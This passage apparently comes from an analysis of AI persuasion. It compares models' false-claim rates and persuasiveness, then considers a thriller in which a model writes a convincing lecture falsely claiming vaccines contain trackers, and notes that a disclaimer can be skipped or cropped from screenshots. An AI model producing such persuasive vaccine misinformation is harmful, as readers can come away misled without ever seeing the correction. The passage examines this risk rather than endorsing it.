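| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 points |

The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of the other two models, and Claude was at least as persuasive. This shows that a model can change people's minds a good deal without relying mostly on falsehoods, though the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that accuracy made Claude more persuasive. A thriller with a perfectly accurate background could also change readers' minds this way, and the accuracy might make Dr Hale seem more believable to a reader who checked the facts.

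The model could add an author's note after the last chapter, explaining that no vaccine contains a tracker and that a pet chip can't track an animal's location, and saying which parts of the lecture it made up. But Ana can skip the note, unlike the participants whom Costello and colleagues corrected, and Ben's screenshot won't include it.
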